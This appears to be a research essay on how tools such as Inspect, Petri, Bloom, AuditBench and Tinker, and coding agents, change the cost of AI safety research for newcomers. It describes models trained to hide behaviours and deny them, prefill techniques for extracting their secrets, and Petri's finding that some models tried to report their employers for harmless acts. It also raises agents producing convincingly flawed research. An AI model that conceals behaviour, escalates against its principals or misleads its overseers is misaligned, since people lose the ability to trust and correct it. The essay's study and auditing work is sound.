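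A researcher can run one of these tests with a single command. Most need only an estimated half a gigabyte of free memory, according to the documentation for Inspect Evals' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026). The model can run on its provider's computers, so a newcomer can pay for each use instead of renting a GPU.

Petri, a tool Anthropic released in October 2025, is for exploring behaviour that no existing test covers. The researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, such as an AI agent finding evidence of wrongdoing in its employer's files. An auditor model plays the user, invents the files and tools, and can rewind the conversation to try something else. A judge model then scores the transcripts for deception and other behaviour. Anthropic says testing a hypothesis takes minutes of hands-on work. In its pilot, which ran 111 scenarios on 14 models, some models tried to report their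 employers even when the supposed wrongdoing was explicitly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean.

Bloom, released that December, measures how often a known behaviour occurs. The researcher describes the behaviour, and language models write scenarios that might provoke it, act them out and score the results. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) report in *Bloom* that they produced benchmarks for four behaviours in a few days and ran them on 16 models. The best judge model's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the scores they gave 40 transcripts by hand.

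Bloom's results still depend on which model conducts the conversations. In one test, Gupta and colleagues compared a normal model with one instructed to become increasingly peppy. The gap between them was about 6 points on a ten-point scale with most of the conducting models, but only 1 point with GPT-5. A newcomer who happened to use GPT-5 might have concluded that the peppy model was normal.

### Models that keep secrets

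Someone practising auditing needs a model that is hiding something, and needs to know what it is hiding to check the answer. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained and released three kinds of such models. One gives hints about a secret word, one obeys encoded instructions, and one answers as if it knew the user's gender. All three deny it when asked. One of the techniques that worked best across all three was to start the model's answer with words like "My secret is:" and let it continue, which requires no access to the model's internals.

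Cywiński and colleagues built all three on models that already had public SAEs. So these SAEs seem to have influenced the choice of models in auditing research as well as in interpretability research.

A larger collection followed in February 2026. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, gave versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. They used two ways of implanting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess, which makes 56 models. An AI investigator then talked to each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. The investigator's success rate depended on what else it could use:

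| Investigator's equipment | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a user's message for the model to write | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus the start of an answer for the model to finish | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a steering vector for honesty | 22.3% |

In the three most successful setups, another model wrote a varied set of prompts for the investigator. Without those prompts, the same techniques did no better than chat. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. Other interpretability tools helped with some of the easier-to-audit models but often made results worse on the harder ones.

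Training a hidden behaviour into a model may also make that behaviour unusually easy or hard to find. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that the success of interpretability methods depends strongly on how researchers trained the model. Some planted behaviours may barely be present. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked whether each of 13 AuditBench models showed its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the ordinary Qwen 3 14B did. Only 7 met both conditions, so an auditor who finds no hidden behaviour in one of the other six may be right.

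*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses Qwen models that their developer trained to conceal facts on politically sensitive subjects. This is more realistic than planting secrets in a model, but it covers only one kind of secret.

Making a new model of this kind has become easier too. Tinker, a service the AI company Thinking Machines announced in October 2025, fine-tunes open models for its customers. According to VentureBeat, users write the training procedure in ordinary Python, and Thinking Machines runs it on its own hardware. Because Tinker uses LoRA, several customers can share one copy of the underlying model.

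### Have newcomers moved?

Most evidence of uptake comes from the organisations that made the tools. The AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* counts more than 240 contributors to Inspect. It also reports that Apollo Research gave up its own evaluation software after a three-month trial of Inspect, and quotes an employee of METR, another evaluation organisation, calling Inspect "absolutely central" to METR's work. An outside index, Ecosyste.ms, recorded 1,281 bookmarks and 286 copies of the code on GitHub.

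These figures show that people use Inspect, but not that it changed anyone's topic. Apollo and METR were already evaluating models. Anthropic's list of early Petri users is better evidence of a change, because it includes MATS scholars and Anthropic Fellows, who are often new to the field. But Anthropic gives no numbers, and nothing shows what those people would have studied without Petri.

There is even less evidence for Tinker. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that, according to Thinking Machines, researchers at Redwood Research had adopted it. Redwood Research's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* predicts that Tinker will lead to more safety papers that use reinforcement learning on big models. Counting papers could test that prediction, but no count seems to be available yet.

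Papers by other researchers are better evidence of interest in the practice models. By October 2026, *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) had also used AuditBench, in research on transferring beliefs between versions of a model. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls auditing games, in which an investigator looks for a planted behaviour, a prominent way to test interpretability tools. So some of this growth is happening inside interpretability. A student who starts by auditing a model with a secret word may later use the model's SAE, and could then appear in a count of topics as a gain for either auditing or interpretability.

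Evaluation and auditing projects could also become more common because newer models show more behaviour worth testing, which would attract people even if the software were poor. MATS applications could help separate this explanation from the effect of better tools, too. The claim that researchers' choices depend on how easy a topic is to enter would be doubtful if good tools had been available for a few years and applicants' interests had hardly changed. For now, the new tools don't settle whether the claim is true.

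### What can coding agents already do?

Most of these tools help with one kind of experiment, but coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision) can reduce the programming needed for research on almost any topic. Two studies from summer 2026 tested how much of the other research work these agents can do, and got very different results.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten known failures to reduce, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, and trained a small model (Gemma 2 2B for deception) for about half an hour on one GPU. A separate program scored the result, and the agents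 could see one another's scores before trying again.

The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

A method that raises a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1.0. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of this fraction across three to five benchmarks, which falls to zero if any score fails to improve. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that damaged the model's general abilities. For each of the ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, so the improvement extended beyond the benchmarks used for scoring.

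For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. Each researcher had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues stress. The researchers submitted an idea and never saw how it scored, while the agents could try about 150 methods per failure. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's abilities, a problem a researcher might have fixed after seeing one failed run. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also overstates how good the winning method is. If 150 equally good methods each had a random error of around 2 percentage points, the top scorer would look about 5 points better than it was.

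The price matters more for the cost of getting started. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour, so running five agents for 48 hours costs $960, plus about 75 hours of GPU time. Eight hours of one researcher's time cost them $1,200. Neither figure includes the cost of building the system or checking the benchmarks, but they have released the system and the benchmarks.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents much vaguer problems. They gave an agent the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, along with six days, $3,000 for running the AI model and additional money for GPUs. One question was how language models' personas are structured and how to control them, which is close to research on steering. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed what the agent had written.

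The agent did all the engineering. It repaired broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected it to get stuck in errors it couldn't fix. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agent lacked judgement. On the personas question, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. It abandoned reasonable hypotheses because of small tests on examples it had picked by hand. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found, but the agent mostly responded by adding caveats. It finished with more than half its budget for AI use unspent.

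Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. A repeat of one project with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan further tests with newer models, which may not have these weaknesses.

### Do agents erase interpretability's advantage?

Agents save the most time on topics where programming takes up most of a project. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a first project on a topic with good tools takes 1 day of programming, 1 day of running experiments and 3 days of interpreting the results. On a topic without good tools, the same steps take 15, 5 and 5 days.

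| | Topic with tools | Topic without tools | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 5 days | 25 days | 5.0 |
| Agents program ten times faster | 4.1 days | 11.5 days | 2.8 |
| Agents also check results ten times faster, but only on the topic with tools | 1.4 days | 11.5 days | 8.2 |

In the middle row, agents remove much of the advantage that good software gave the easier topic. In the last row, that topic also has a score that an agent can improve without asking anyone, and its lead grows.

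Interpretability falls between these two cases. An agent can calculate a probe's accuracy or a steering vector's score on a benchmark. Judging whether a feature's label is right or an explanation of a behaviour is complete usually takes much more thought, and the rejected personas paper suggests that good steering tools don't replace it. The last row fits training a model against safety benchmarks better than it fits most interpretability. So agents may draw newcomers away from interpretability without sending them to the topics that have had the weakest tools. Chen and colleagues chose failures with public benchmarks, which they contrast with scalable oversight, where success is harder to measure.

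Another danger, described in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), is that an agent given hard-to-check work could produce convincing research with an error that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers might then trust a system that isn't safe. A newcomer using an agent to study debate faces a small version of this problem, since they may not know enough to spot errors in a fluent write-up.

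Agents might also make newcomers' projects more alike. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98% of the methods for reducing flattery used the same basic approach, which was already prominent in the literature. The scores still improved, but if hundreds of newcomers ask similar agents for a project idea, many may end up with the same one.

Agents could make quick results less attractive to researchers on every topic. A working steering demonstration used to show a mentor that an applicant could program and persevere. If an agent can produce one in an afternoon, it is much weaker evidence of those abilities, and applicants may need to show good judgement instead.

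### What stays expensive?

Newcomers still can't examine the internals of the most capable models before release. Cywiński and colleagues noted in 2025 that even outside auditors generally get only the text a model produces. Chen and colleagues could run one experiment on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 because two of them work at Anthropic. An independent researcher with the same agents would have had to use an open model.

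Serious evaluations also need more than Inspect. AISI lists secure places to run untrusted code, a way to control spending on model providers, and computers large enough for the biggest open models. It has published its methods and some of its code, but a team that uses them still needs people to run the computers.

Long training runs also remain out of reach. Tinker makes it easier to adjust an existing model, but not to train a large one from scratch, which researchers might need to do to study how a dangerous goal first develops. In Chen and colleagues' study, agents could try hundreds of ideas because each run took half an hour. But the researchers warn that some failures may appear only when a model works for days, so testing one idea could take many long runs.

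Scalable oversight research often needs human participants, and experiments with people cost about as much as before. Paying the 28 researchers $150 an hour would have cost about $34,000 if they had all used their full eight hours. A language model can replace human participants in a pilot, but it may not make the same mistakes.

Researchers also have to decide whether a result matters, and neither study shows agents doing this well. Chen and colleagues chose the failures and benchmarks before the agents started, and Kirgis and colleagues' agent couldn't tell that its paper wasn't good enough.

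### What could tool builders, mentors and funders do?

Tool builders could turn to topics that have little software, and debate is a good candidate. A public set of questions, recorded debates and human verdicts would let a newcomer test an automated judge in an afternoon, without recruiting anyone. It would be less useful for testing a new debating strategy, because nobody would have judged the debates that strategy produced. The best evidence that new tools would draw researchers to these topics comes from other sciences, where cheaper satellite images and laboratory mice attracted new researchers. Nobody seems to have shown that a new tool moved people between AI safety topics. For agent foundations, it isn't clear what tool to build, and paying for more mentors might help more.

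Funders who support such tools should expect to pay for upkeep. Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new evaluations in May 2026 because maintaining quality in one package was "not sustainable". Contributors now host their own evaluations and register them, and most quality checks inform users without blocking a submission. By November, the project accepted code changes only from people it had approved in advance. Its maintainers have sought money through Manifund, a crowdfunding site.

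Every release could come with baseline results. In their *Technical Contribution Guide*, the maintainers of Inspect Evals ask for results from at least one leading model so that they can check that an evaluation works as intended. Baselines are also useful for research methods. AuditBench's first users could see straight away that varied prompts beat SAEs at finding hidden behaviour, whereas people who downloaded the early SAEs waited a year or more for such broad comparisons. The check that only 7 of 13 models passed is a reason to also publish evidence that the material itself works. These examples support using baselines to avoid wasted projects, but there seems to be no evidence on whether baselines change which topic a newcomer picks.

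Tool builders could also publish usage data. It's hard to learn much about newcomers from a count of contributors or bookmarks, so Neuronpedia, Tinker and similar services could ask new users, with their consent, whether this is their first safety project and what else they considered. Training programmes could publish applicants' preferred topics each year. Nobody appears to have tested whether such figures would change anyone's choice, but without them it's hard to tell whether the other remedies work.

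Mentors decide what earns credit in an application. They could let applicants use agents freely, offer a problem from a neglected topic alongside the usual ones, and give most of the credit for choosing the experiment and interpreting the result. Kirgis and colleagues' findings suggest that people still add most in those two tasks. But this reasoning is based on what agents do badly, and no selection programme seems to have published a trial of this approach.

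Funders are in the best position to find out whether cheap experiments change which topics researchers choose. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offers up to $50,000 in Tinker credits for safety research on open models. If a scheme like this had more good applicants than grants, the funder could choose among them by lottery and ask everyone a year later what they were working on. The winners and losers would be similar, except that only the winners would have received credits. Everyone in the lottery would already have wanted to use the tool, so the result might not apply to people who had never considered the topic.
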